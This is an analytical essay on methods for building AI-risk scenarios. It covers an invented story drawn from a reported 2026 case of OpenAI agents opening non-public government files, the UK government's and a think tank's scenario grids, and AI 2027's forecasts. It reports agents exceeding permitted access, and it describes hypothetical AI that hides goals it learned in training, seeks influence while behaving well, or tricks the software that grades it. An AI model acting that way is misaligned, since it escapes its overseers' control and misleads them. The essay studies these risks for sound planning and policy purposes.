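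These events fall into two groups, one about who knew what and when, and the other about publicity. On 18 September the responsible minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. The publicity events could become a scenario in which such an agreement keeps other agencies from learning that they are at risk.

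The next table turns the first group into a story about a different developer and four agencies. The story is set in the future, so "fact" means that the same step has already happened in the Medicare case.

| Step in the story | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| During an internal test, a developer's agent opens non-public files at a government agency. | Fact | The Medicare portal, June 2026. |
| The same test leads the agent to three more agencies, where it also opens non-public files. | Inference | The Medicare agent tried another agency first, and OpenAI's agents reached at least five government sites in all. |
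| The developer finds the first intrusion nearly eight weeks later, in a review of old runs. | Fact | OpenAI had recorded the breach by day 54. |
| It checks all four intrusions before it writes to anyone. | Inference | OpenAI held back one notice to establish the facts, and four take longer to check. |
| It emails each agency separately at a public address. | Inference | OpenAI contacted Services Australia this way. |
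| Two agencies read the email within two days. The third leaves it unread for three weeks, and the fourth has stopped using the address. | Invention | Services Australia took about 36 hours. |
| The two agencies rate their own incidents as low impact, and ministers hear a week later. | Inference | Services Australia gave the same rating, and the Prime Minister's office heard after nine days. |
| A minister announces that two agencies are affected. The third then opens its email. | Invention | Marles's early account of the other sites also proved incomplete. |
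| Ministers stop trusting the count and close every public statistics portal for a month. Hospitals plan for winter without current figures. | Invention | Services Australia took one portal offline as a precaution. |

The documented steps support the delay, but all the serious harm comes from invented steps. A minister who reads the story has good reason to worry about late notice, though the closure of every portal is only a possibility that nobody has observed.

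Working backwards shows that the minister can give the wrong number only if nobody in government has asked the developer for a full list. This is a weak point in the scenario, because in the real case the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also handles cybersecurity, contacted OpenAI the day after it heard of the breach and could easily have asked. But officials arranged the call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for five days later. The scenario remains plausible if the minister speaks during a similar gap.

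The backward check also identifies a missing safeguard. By the time the developer writes its emails, it has a list of all four agencies, but no single government office receives that list. The real records show a similar gap. On 19 September someone in the minister's office asked by text whether the agency had brought in the AI Safety Institute, and the security chief replied that it had not.

The story also depends on assumptions that the table doesn't list. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties even before it fully understands an incident, and that it had just warned the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. The developer in the story must therefore lack that practice or abandon it. The story also assumes either that no law requires prompt notice or that the law allows time to check first. The second possibility matters to anyone drafting such a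 law, as the Medicare case shows. A 72-hour limit that began when OpenAI recorded the incident would have expired in mid-August. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", so the email of 10 September might have met a limit that began only once the company had confirmed the facts.

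### Starting from the expected future

Managers may dismiss a scenario built from unfamiliar events, so the incremental variant starts from the "official future", the one the organisation's plans already depend on. Van der Heijden recommended keeping a surprise-free scenario in the set because it ties the others to what decision makers believe. The writer describes this expected future, lists the conditions it depends on, introduces an event that breaks one of them, and follows the consequences until the plan fails or recovers. The writer then repeats the exercise with a different condition.

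The brief that officials prepared on 18 September contains an official future of this kind. It described the Medicare incident as low impact, with no regulatory implications. In that future, the agency would repair or retire the old portal and the matter would end there. This assumes that the problem stays within one agency and that the public accepts a late notice. A writer could have dropped the first assumption by supposing that OpenAI found more sites. Within weeks, OpenAI had confirmed more sites, and a taskforce and a parliamentary inquiry were examining the case.

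Trend impact analysis does the same with numbers. The analyst estimates when an event first noticeably affects the trend, when the effect peaks and when it settles, as well as how large it is at its peak and once it has settled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency expects 40 security reports a month. An AI developer then reviews its old test runs and begins to send notices. The number of reports starts to rise after one week, peaks at 160 in the second month, and settles at 60 from the sixth month because other developers have begun similar reviews. The agency can now ask whether the team that reads its inbox once a day could cope with four times the usual load. The event itself is realistic, since OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by October and was still reviewing its data.

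Bishop and colleagues give a good reason to begin with the baseline. The expected future rarely happens in full, but surprises don't change everything, and futurists have often overestimated how much would change. The drawback is that the organisation keeps any assumption nobody thinks to question. If the officials had varied only the number of agencies, they would still have assumed that each notice reaches someone who reads it.

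### Illustrative cases in writing about AI risk

People writing about advanced AI in 2018 and 2019 had few real incidents to build on, so they invented many of their cases almost entirely. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) contains short stories about digital, physical and political security. In one, the police come for an office worker after software flags him as a threat because he has complained online and prepared for a protest. Brundage and colleagues did not present the stories as forecasts, and they warned that some might never become technically possible and that people would invent other misuses.

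Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger claim in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture of a sudden takeover by a malicious machine was probably wrong, and he described two other routes to disaster. In the first, institutions use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes, and people gradually lose the ability to steer the result. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They behave well while that serves them, and later many of them fail together during a crisis. Both stories are useful because they show how a disaster could happen without a single moment of takeover. But Christiano also called them more realistic than the usual picture, and that claim about likelihood needs evidence beyond the stories.

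Other researchers soon used the stories as categories. Clarke and colleagues asked researchers to assign probabilities to five kinds of AI catastrophe: Christiano's two stories, superintelligence, war and misuse. Respondents could also choose "Other". Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* starts from this survey and develops a longer catalogue of disasters that human decisions about AI could cause. ("Transformative" AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Each scenario comes with a story. In "Cascading Collapse", for example, an attack on one country's financial services spreads through connected AI systems until tens of millions of people lose access to their money.

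Martin wrote the stories so that readers would have the same risk in mind, which is sensible because a phrase such as "misuse of AI" covers very different events. He also scored each scenario from 1 to 10 for how likely it was and how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. He says he based the scores on "initial intuition and judgement" and meant them to set research priorities, so quoting them as measured risks would be a misuse.

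The scores may also favour risks with a clear story. Martin rates war as the biggest threat, partly because the paths from war to catastrophe are clear. He rates "Decay", his term for a slow weakening of society, as plausible but less severe, partly because he sees no obvious path from it to catastrophe. He could be right about both, but a path can also be unclear because few people have studied it, and his report is meant to examine risks that have received less study than takeover by AI.

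### What one case can establish

One coherent case is enough to refute the claim that something could not happen, and a documented case refutes it outright. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Nobody can now argue, as an official might have before 2026, that a government agency would always notice such an intrusion by itself.

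An invented case is weaker evidence than a real one. Each step has to be possible, and so does the combination. In the four-agency story, a developer careful enough to check every intrusion also emails a notice to an address that nobody uses. Such a company could exist, since investigators and the staff who send notices may work in different teams, but the writer should explain this. If a step contradicts something known, the case can't refute anything until the writer fixes that step.

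A case can also expose a missing safeguard, even if its ending is unlikely. The four-agency story suggests that one government office should receive the complete list of affected agencies. A government can check whether it has such an office without knowing how likely the portals are to close. The case may be enough to justify the office if it would cost little, but an expensive safeguard needs evidence about how often it would help.

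We need other evidence to estimate how often an event happens. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, but dividing the incidents found by the runs searched would give only the rate at which one company's review detects misbehaviour in its own tests. That rate would not show how often governments hear about an intrusion late, or how often other developers miss one. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar Australian case, so the rate probably differs between companies. Each condition added to a scenario also makes it less probable, even if it makes the scenario more convincing.

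Collecting more cases also cannot show that the list of routes is complete. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, the median respondent gave 20% to "Other", although the five named options already covered the best-known routes. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median confidence rating of 2 out of 7. Martin used their descriptions of "Other" to redraw his categories, adding routes such as failures in automated infrastructure. This was a good use of the answers, but it could only add routes that a respondent had already imagined.

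### Cases chosen to suit a conclusion

The more serious objection to illustrative cases is that their authors choose them. A writer can pick a careless company to argue for strict regulation, or a careful one to argue against it. The four-agency story has this problem, because every invented step makes the delay or its consequences worse.

A company lobbyist could build the opposite story from the same records. In October Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its training in real time and that an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. In the lobbyist's story, the alarm sounds, the developer warns four agencies within 48 hours, and their staff repair the weakness before anyone loses data. This story has at least as much documented support as the first, and its main facts are more recent. A reader who saw only one of the stories could form a firm view about regulation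 that the evidence doesn't justify.

Writers can limit this problem by deciding how to select events before they start looking. For a scenario about reporting rules, they might collect every AI incident that a developer disclosed to a government in 2026, early or late. The collection will then include any prompt notices, and writers who leave them out of the story have to explain why. Writing a second case from the same facts with the opposite ending also helps. If the two endings differ because of one link, such as how soon the developer detects the intrusion, that link is the one to investigate.

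It is also better if someone else estimates a case's probability, since a writer who has spent weeks on a story may find it hard to call it unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal for AI catastrophes separates the two jobs for insurance purposes, and the same division would suit Martin's scores. People who would lose from the conclusion can be useful critics of the links. These steps make the choice of cases easier to challenge, though they don't make the cases a representative sample.

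If the writer has marked which steps are invented, readers can remove them and see how much of the recommendation is still supported. Without its invented steps, the four-agency story no longer supports the claim that late notice could close the country's statistics portals. The proposal for a central reporting office keeps some support, because the AI Safety Institute did learn of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

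## Building a set of scenarios from a grid of uncertainties

Writers who build a scenario up from events choose which events to include, so they can steer the story towards a conclusion. In deductive construction, a group first agrees on the critical uncertainties, the factors it judges both highly important to the outcome and highly uncertain. It then combines the possible states of these factors and writes stories only for the combinations it keeps. This makes it harder to leave out an unwelcome future without anyone noticing, although the group still chooses the factors and which combinations to drop.

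### Two uncertainties, four scenarios

The best-known version crosses two critical uncertainties to make a grid of four scenarios. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, divide the standard workshop into eight stages:

1. Settle the question and how far ahead the scenarios should look.
2. List the driving forces. Participants write them on notes, first alone and then as a group. In one example the numbering on the notes reaches 124.
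3. Sort related notes into clusters and name each one. In another example, eight notes on matters such as interest rates, zoning and demand for rented property became "level of growth in inner city housing".
4. Give each cluster two outcomes that are extreme but still plausible.
5. Place the clusters on a chart of impact against predictability, and pick the two that combine the most impact with the most uncertainty.
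6. Cross the two outcomes of one with the two outcomes of the other.
7. List the main features of the four futures that result.
8. Split into sub-groups to write the stories, including the key events, their order and the reasons for them.

Suppose the invented software firm holds this workshop, looking two years ahead, to decide whether agents should change its payment software without review. It picks the number of faults that agents cause and the attitude of insurers as its uncertainties.

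| | Insurers cover unreviewed changes | Insurers insist on human approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents cause fewer faults than programmers** | The firm stops reviewing changes, and its reviewers find other jobs. | Reviewers approve hundreds of changes a day and almost never find anything wrong. |
| **Agents cause more faults than programmers** | The firm releases changes quickly and claims for the failures, until its premium jumps. | The firm reviews everything, and its products fall behind. |

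The two factors are correlated, because insurers respond to claims. If they always moved together, the grid would hold only two real scenarios. A group can therefore ask how long each mixed case could last. Insurers might need more than a year of claims to notice that agents are causing faults, so the bottom-left case could last for most of the two years. The firm may also lose the most in that case.

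The grid also leaves out middle cases. For example, agents might cause fewer faults in routine changes and more in rare, complicated ones, which fits neither row. One remedy is to give each factor a third state. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, gives the example of crossing three dates for human-level AI (in about 5 years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. That produces nine scenarios, which is already a lot to write. People can also start to treat the middle case as their best guess, as happened at Shell.

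The choice of axes is partly arbitrary, since another group could easily rank the clusters differently. The third-ranked cluster, such as whether the firm's programmers keep the skill to review code, becomes a detail in the stories or disappears. A quick check is to replace one axis with that cluster and redraw the grid. If the new scenarios would change the firm's decision, two axes were too few.

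Wright and colleagues have a different objection. They think the standard method tends to produce plausible scenarios that surprise nobody, because participants reason forwards from familiar causes and current news. They base this judgement on practice, but Wack made a similar complaint about his own French grid.

To counter it, they suggest starting from the organisation's objectives. The group imagines extreme success and extreme failure at each one, works out what could cause them, and then asks whether something even more extreme is plausible. If not, the group writes down why. For the software firm, extreme failure might be a week without payments. One possible cause is that the firm uses the same AI model to write changes and to check them, so the model misses its own mistakes. The group would not have found this cause from either axis of the grid.

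They also suggest having four sub-groups each write one scenario, criticise the other three and then revise their own. This can improve the stories, but it comes too late to change the axes.

### Combining more than two factors

Morphological analysis extends the grid to more factors. The analyst lists the possible states of each factor, removes the contradictory combinations, and chooses scenarios from the rest. The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added, and Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through them directly at about four to six factors, depending on how many states each has.

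Two studies went past this limit. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well European competition law would cope with AI, had 486 combinations, so they assessed each factor separately instead. This is manageable but misses interactions between factors. For example, someone might prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than 5, but prefer 5 if making AI safe turns out to be easy. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors with 47 possible states in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts for forecasts on each factor and used software to find four scenarios that represented clusters of the answers. These scenarios summarise what the experts expect, so they are unlikely to reveal a future that the experts have overlooked.

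Analysts usually reduce the number of combinations by testing pairs of states. If two states can't occur together, they can remove every combination that contains both. Six factors with five states each make 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs, because there are 15 ways to choose two factors and each choice gives 5 × 5 pairs of states. Analysts can write down the reason for excluding each pair so that other people can challenge it.

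Testing pairs of states has two weaknesses. It can miss three states that are incompatible even though any two of them fit together. It also gives great weight to single judgements. With five two-state factors, excluding one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, a quarter of the possible futures, even if somebody excluded it only because it seemed odd.

### The British government's two sets

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed during 2023. The office began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, level of use, and global cooperation. It then gave each of the five an axis with an extreme outcome for 2030 at each end. At one end of the capability axis, AI only responds to requests under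 human oversight, and at the other it sets its own goals and improves itself.

Five axes with two ends each make 32 combinations. The office tested each outcome against every other and removed particularly implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted to help choose the final five. The office called its two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and put the detail back when it wrote the stories.

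Its account of the method doesn't list the pairs it excluded, so a reader can't tell whether a missing scenario was contradictory or merely unfamiliar. Excluding as few as four pairs can cut 32 combinations to 13, so very few judgements may have decided the result.

The office also deliberately left out any largely benign future. It wanted to test policies against scenarios in which the British government had not yet intervened, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would need intervention. The five troubled futures therefore don't show that AI will probably go badly.

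In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios. It separated job losses from the level of use, which gave it six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5. A score of 1 is the lowest plausible outcome for 2030 and 5 is the highest, so even a 1 for capability means AI far more capable than in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
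|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In "Slow Burn", share prices fall in 2028, organisations give AI systems little autonomy, and job losses are mostly in junior and routine roles. "Open Frontier" has the same level of AI capability, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, almost match the best commercial ones. AI is cheap, many companies compete, and criminals and governments use AI for cyberattacks that defenders struggle to stop.

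In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In the first, allied countries agree on safety standards and unemployment stays stable. In the second, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, only half the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, and much of the profit leaves Britain. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task from 2029. The United States and China race each other, and the leading system controls critical infrastructure while hiding goals it picked up in training.

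The update reports no new elimination count or vote, and it seems to be mainly a revision of the earlier stories. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. The office also added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities. "Take-Off" scores 1 for safety, while its predecessor scored 4, although the theme is much the same. "Slow Burn" scores 3 for access in the scenario itself but 2 in the office's comparison with the old set. The scores therefore work better as labels for the stories than as measurements.

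According to the office's glossary, axes should be independent. But an annex describes how each of the six factors tends to affect others. Higher capability probably means lower security, because safety measures tend to lag behind, and greater security can mean more job losses, because people give trusted systems more autonomy. The glossary's ideal is too strict, because if the factors were independent, the analyst would have no inconsistent combinations to remove. It is more important that the analyst should state each link and treat it as a tendency rather than a fixed rule.

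The office says it generally assumed in its scenarios that more capable AI will be more widely used, but it accepts that this could be wrong, for example if laws or high costs limit adoption. As a result, adoption scores are at most 3 in scenarios where capability is 1, and at least 4 where capability is higher. A department that expects powerful AI but slow adoption would have to write that scenario itself.

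The office states other limits. The scenarios have no separate axis for effects on society, such as loneliness and inequality. A shortage of computing power or energy could restrict AI use in more of the scenarios than their narratives suggest. Public trust might be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led the government to intervene, but the scenarios deliberately exclude British policy.

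### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another. It left out most of the others because it saw them as "upstream" causes, such as a recession, or "downstream" effects, such as job losses.

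The treatment of job losses shows how much the choice of axes depends on who chooses them. The think tank dropped job losses because they follow largely from what AI can do, while the Government Office for Science gave them an axis because the same AI could either replace workers or assist them. The office's choice is better for an employment ministry, while the think tank's may be better for a treaty negotiator. A factor without an axis can still appear in a story. The think tank gave no axis to a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan, which it classed as upstream, but one of its endings includes an invasion of Taiwan.

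Each of the nine factors has two states, with a written threshold between them:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI can make AI research at least three times faster.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers know how to make AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work ("scalable alignment").
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
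- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Powerful open-weight models are available.
- The American and Chinese governments are both running large projects to win an AI race.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI.

Exact thresholds make the factors easier to discuss, but they hide middle cases. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up about twofold by October 2026. This is below the threshold of three, so the company would fall in the same category as one where AI had not sped up research at all.

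Nine factors with two states each make 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The think tank describes its elimination of combinations as heuristic and doesn't say how many remained, but the four exclusions it lists are enough to calculate the number.

| Excluded combination | Main reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 512 |
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment | Relevance: misaligned AI is less dangerous if it stays less capable | 384 |
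| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no international agreement | Plausibility | 336 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Relevance: misuse matters more to policymakers | 252 |
| A US–China race without automated AI research | Plausibility: governments would not see enough at stake | 210 |

An excluded pair normally removes a quarter of the combinations, and an excluded trio removes an eighth. The last exclusion removes only a sixth of what remains because the alignment exclusion has already removed half of the combinations without automated research. Multiplying the surviving combinations from separate groups of factors confirms the total. Five of the eight combinations of research, alignment and race survive, as do seven of the eight for front-runner, American lead and agreement, and three of the four for open-weight models and guardrails. The state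 of AI agents is unrestricted, so both its values remain and the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

The think tank made only two of the four exclusions because it considered the futures implausible, and those two alone would leave 336 combinations. It removed another 126 because it considered them less useful to its readers, though it says that harmless open-weight models are not unlikely. Leaving out the harmless case is a legitimate editorial choice, but the resulting set would give a one-sided answer to someone deciding whether to restrict open-weight models.

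The printed rule for that exclusion also doesn't match the explanation. The think tank says it left out open-weight models *without* large-scale misuse, but the rule is "open-weight models = 1, guardrails = 0", which removes the case where guardrails fail and misuse is most likely. This is probably a slip, because one of the published endings is about criminals using an open-weight model. Correcting the rule to "guardrails = 1" still leaves 210 combinations, but a different set. Even the corrected rule only loosely matches the explanation, because the guardrails factor is defined to cover closed models and biological design tools, not open-weight models.

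The exclusion about alignment is odder. If alignment hardly matters without automated research, the natural step is to merge the solved and unsolved cases, but the printed rule deletes the unsolved one. The deleted case is roughly the situation in 2026, when the Government Office for Science reported that no known method reliably aligns AI with what its operators intend. Taken literally, the rule keeps slow-progress futures only if alignment has been solved, which doesn't fit the published slow-progress scenario, where agents learn to trick the software that grades them.

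The exclusion about the American lead has a similar problem. The list of factors defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the exclusion defines it as at least a year. Under the first definition, the exclusion makes sense for an American front-runner, which can't be both more and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. But the exclusion also removes any future in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead and there is no international agreement, and the think tank gives no separate reason for that.

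The plausibility judgement about the arms race is also open to challenge. Governments can start racing before a technology becomes decisive because they expect that it will. The British "Open Frontier" scenario combines slow progress with high tension between American and Chinese blocs, which is close to the kind of future the think tank ruled out.

Together, the exclusions raise the share of scenarios with fast progress. Half of the original 512 combinations include automated AI research, compared with 168 (80%) of the remaining 210. These shares are not probabilities, but a team that picked at random from the remaining combinations would mostly get scenarios with fast progress.

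The think tank's staff grouped the remaining scenarios into about ten typical stories by asking whether changing one factor would change a scenario's implications for decisions. They then invited comments from twenty outside experts, none of whom worked directly for an AI company. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but in response to the feedback they added a second ending in which the rivalry settles into a long standoff.

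Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios, each with two endings. The think tank started with nine factors but returned to something close to a two-by-two grid to explain the scenarios, using only two main variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

The paired endings are the most useful feature because readers can see which event separates them and watch for it. In the slow-progress scenario, "Plateau", both endings share a history until mid-2027, when the leading company finishes an enormous training run. In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains, investors leave, and people get used to cheap and useful AI. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A competitor releases an open-weight model of similar ability, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and hackers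 use the unprotected versions for a wave of cyberattacks.

### Varying only the pace of progress

The OECD published a simpler set of four scenarios in February 2026. They describe how AI innovation might advance or slow down by 2030, so they differ mainly in how fast capability improves.

An analyst who uses a single factor avoids correlated axes and excluded pairs, and can include as many middle cases as readers will accept. But pace alone can't distinguish "Slow Burn" from "Open Frontier", or "Augmented Growth" from "Transformation Economy".

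The OECD offers its four scenarios as a baseline for studying possible impacts, and they suit that purpose. But a ministry shouldn't use them alone to test a policy whose success depends on how employers, criminals or other governments respond.

### Choosing a diverse final set

After the inconsistent combinations are removed, someone still has to choose a few of the rest. The Government Office for Science wanted diverse and interesting scenarios, and used a vote to help find them. But diversity is a property of the whole set, and people usually vote for one scenario at a time, so a vote could select five similar futures. Voters can't compare every possible set, because thirteen candidates make 1,287 sets of five, but organisers can draw up a few contrasting sets and let experts choose between them.

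A simple first test is whether each end of every factor appears in at least one scenario. The office's 2026 set passes for all six factors. But the highest level of capability appears only in "Take-Off", which also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a policy fails in that scenario, readers cannot tell from the set whether rapid progress, poor security or international rivalry caused the failure. A second take-off scenario with good security would help to separate these causes, even if the office thinks it less likely.

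If two scenarios would lead to the same decisions, one of them can be dropped. This is a better test than adding up the differences in their scores, which can mislead. "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" are the closest pair in the set, only 8 points apart out of a possible 24. Yet in one, AI mostly does what its operators intend, and in the other, a system with hidden goals controls critical infrastructure. For someone working on AI safety, that difference matters more than all the others combined.

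In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) propose using software to find the set of scenarios. They argue that a workshop produces only three to five scenarios, reflects its members' biases and takes too much work to repeat whenever conditions change. They also point out that morphological analysis yields an end state without the events that lead to it.

The program Polyscene needs a description of the present, a list of possible events, and rules about what each event requires and changes. The analyst also chooses the drivers, the factors that distinguish one future from another, and sets a maximum number of events. The program then looks for every combination of driver values that a permitted sequence of events can produce, and returns one scenario for each. It doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures.

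For example, the drivers in a simplified version of Shell's oil exercise are whether the oil producers stay united and whether the Middle East is at peace. In one sequence, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the producers impose an embargo. In another, the producers split and the economy grows. Under one rule, an embargo can't remain in force once the producers have split. The program applies this rule at every moment of the story, so it excludes sequences that would pass a check of the starting conditions alone.

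Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on conflicts between six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of war and peace. With at most five events, the program reached eight outcomes. Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one outcome, including all three that actually went to war by January 2026.

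Five pairs chosen at random would include all three only about 2% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because any informed analyst would start with countries that were already hostile. The researchers also wrote their model after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced which events they included. In a second test, on shipping routes, the program found the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

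Polyscene makes the choice of scenarios more systematic and easier to repeat, but the analyst still influences the results because it can only produce events that someone put in the model. Its definition of diversity is also too narrow for some work on AI risk. Two stories count as one scenario if the drivers turn out the same, even if one story begins with an accident and the other with sabotage. A safety team would want to keep both, since a measure that prevents the accident might not stop the sabotage.

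## Writing one dated trajectory step by step

A grid gives a group several end states, and the group then has to work out how each came about. Another approach is to follow a single future forwards, with dates and numbers, and see where it leads. The writer extrapolates the quantities that have a trend and invents or estimates the rest. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which publishes enough of its working for outsiders to check which parts came from data.

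### Write a year, treat it as given, write the next

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, used this method for a workshop in 2021. For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he wrote a history of 2022, wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued in the same way to 2026. He complained that most authors choose an ending first and arrange the story to reach it, which isn't how real events unfold.

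Each year in his account builds on earlier ones. In his 2025, developers combine a language model with game-playing methods and match human experts at the negotiation board game Diplomacy. In his 2026, companies use the same technology to build AI assistants that do paid work. He based some numbers on a trend. For example, he adjusted another researcher's forecast of falling training costs and concluded that a model costing $1 billion to train in 2020 would cost $10 million in 2025. He admitted inventing many other details, and he kept some steps that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of better ones.

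Writing forwards makes it harder to steer towards a conclusion, but a writer who always picks the most likely next step can miss the most likely path. Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments leave AI alone next year and a 40% chance that they regulate it. If they leave it alone, four equally likely things could follow, so each of those paths has a probability of 15%. If they regulate it, one consequence is 90% likely, so that path has a probability of 36%, but the writer would never reach it because regulation was the less likely first step. Mistakes also carry forward into later steps. For example, one scenario had AI beating people at Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so anything that depended on the later date needed rewriting. For both reasons, the writer should go back and revise the whole scenario.

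Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played wargames) and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

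In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and by March 2027 has AI that outperforms its best programmers. That AI speeds up research, and superintelligence follows within a year. The team first wrote a race ending, then added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. The team states that its goal is "predictive accuracy", so the text is a forecast in story form.

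### What the timelines model extrapolates

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the story, estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the AI per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler model extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, which is the model's only purely measured input. METR's fits gave doubling times of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, while another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months. The forecasters weighed these and settled on 4.5 months.

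They also had to judge how long the horizon must become. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, while Lifland chose ten years because METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones and its human testers were not the best in the field. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The last choice was the shape of the curve. Each forecaster gave a probability of 40% or 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 4.5 × n months on an exponential curve and 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months on the accelerating one. Counting from March 2025, their central values give these dates:

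| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (240 hours) | 9.9 | 45 months: December 2028 | 29 months: August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months: April 2031 | 37 months: April 2028 |

The full model gives earlier dates than these because it assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. It also makes small adjustments for cost and for AI systems that companies haven't released.

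The choice of curve moves the date by 16 months in the first row and three years in the second. The forecasters' disagreement about the threshold moves it by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months on the accelerating curve. The shape of the curve therefore matters most, and the data gave little basis for choosing it. The main empirical argument for acceleration was the faster trend since 2024, which the forecasters themselves said rested on few data points.

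Lifland put more weight on a second model. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close each gap between those tasks and real work. A fitted curve put that date in 2026, but the simulation used the forecasters' own ranges for it, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

The estimate for the first gap, reaching longer tasks, again uses METR's trend. Lifland's median estimates for the other six gaps add up to 24.5 months, while those of the forecasting firm FutureSearch add up to 62. One of the six is learning to work without tests that show whether the code is right. Lifland asked a language model to combine three rough ranges for it and kept the answer, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed about right. Another covers anything missing from the list, and its median of 5.5 months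 may be too short. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal.

### From superhuman coders to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. For each later milestone, it estimates how long human researchers would need to get there without AI help or extra computing power for training. It then estimates how much AI would speed up that research.

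| Milestone | Speed-up of research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Model's median date | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) | assumed | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
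| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 times | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

Nineteen years of work at the human pace would take nine months at 25 times that pace and less than one month at 250 times. The simulation raises the speed-up gradually from 25 to 250, and the two median dates are four months apart.

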